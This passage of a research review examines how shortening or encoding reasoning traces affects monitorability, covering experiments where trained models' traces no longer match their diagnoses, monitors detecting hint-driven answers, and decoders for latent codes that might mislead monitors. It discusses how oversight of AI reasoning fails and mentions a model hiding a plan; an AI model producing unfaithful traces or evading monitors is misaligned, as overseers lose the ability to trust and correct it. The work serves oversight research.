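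They then tested how well a trace explains the model's decisions. They gave an observer language model one case and the trained model's answer to it, and had it predict the answer to a similar case. In one dataset, the two cases were patients who differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes. The score is the gain $G$ from above, with the trace replacing the codes.

| Model | Method | Trace shortened by | Gain before | Gain after |
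|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B-Think | L1 | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | GLP | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | GLP | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and method, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. They gave different answers to the same question on different tries, and no explanation can predict an answer that changes from one try to the next. Across the 15 combinations, the change in the gain correlated strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with the change in length (0.46).

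In one example, Olmo3-7B-Think initially diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and named glucose in its traces as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a medium target length, it still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk, but diagnosed diabetes in only about half of the patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. The traces were still easy to read but no longer matched the model's decisions, and the gain on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

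A second set of tests measured whether a monitor could detect an improper influence on an answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints about what a user wanted to hear, or added a sentence to a medical question saying that most colleagues had chosen a particular option, which was wrong. The monitor saw only the trace and had to determine whether the hint had changed the answer. The score builds on a measure from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, which multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it lets pass, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

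On this measure the shorter traces mostly did as well as the long ones, because a model needs only one sentence to mention that a hint influenced it. Scores fell only at very heavy compression, and the drop depended on the trace's length relative to the original model's, not on its absolute length.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found no significant correlation between changes in monitorability and changes in the length of the written reasoning. It studied models that apply the same layers repeatedly before producing each token, and doubled the number of repetitions from four to eight.

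OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer and more detailed traces make a model easier to supervise, according to Particle News' *OpenAI publishes framework showing chain-of-thought monitoring bests output-only oversight*. A developer could use a smaller model with more reasoning, and accept some extra computation in return for better oversight. This finding contrasts with Lewis-Lim and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible, since a model that reasons for longer may reveal more, while training for brevity may remove mostly repetition and leave the revealing sentence in place. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested smaller models and fairly simple influences, so their result may not extend to a model with a complicated plan to hide.

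None of these experiments involved latent codes, which are likely to do worse. Token Assorted always replaces the start of a trace, where a model might naturally comment on the request or on what the user seems to want. Its mathematics codebook has 1,024 entries, all learned from problems and their worked solutions. A remark about pleasing the user would have no code of its own, and the decoder would probably return an ordinary phrase from a mathematics solution instead.

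### A decoder against the alternatives

The best defence of Su and colleagues' position is that an overseer can learn more from a partly readable trace with a decoder than from a fully hidden one. This is very likely true compared with iCoT, which deletes the steps, or Coconut, which passes on raw vectors, because most of the text survives and the codes form a short, fixed list that a monitor can learn. Some safety researchers also support the idea of translation. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may need to train another model to turn a system's reasoning into text that a monitor can use. It also calls for ways to measure which dangerous tasks a model can perform without written reasoning, and such a test would make sense for a model with codes too.

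A decoder helps, however, only if readers know how far to trust its output. A fluent but wrong translation hides the gap that unexplained codes would have made obvious, so a monitor may pass a trace it would otherwise have sent to a person. A decoder could reduce this risk by giving several possible readings with their probabilities, or by marking the words it would have written from the prompt alone.

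Comparing latent codes with fully hidden reasoning also leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to keep the words. Codes saved 65 tokens per answer at 8B, and when a person or a program has to oversee the model, a trace that needs no decoder is worth those extra tokens. The case for codes would be stronger at the more than elevenfold compression that Ramji and colleagues reached, but there the codes replace nearly all the reasoning, so a monitor would depend almost completely on the translation.
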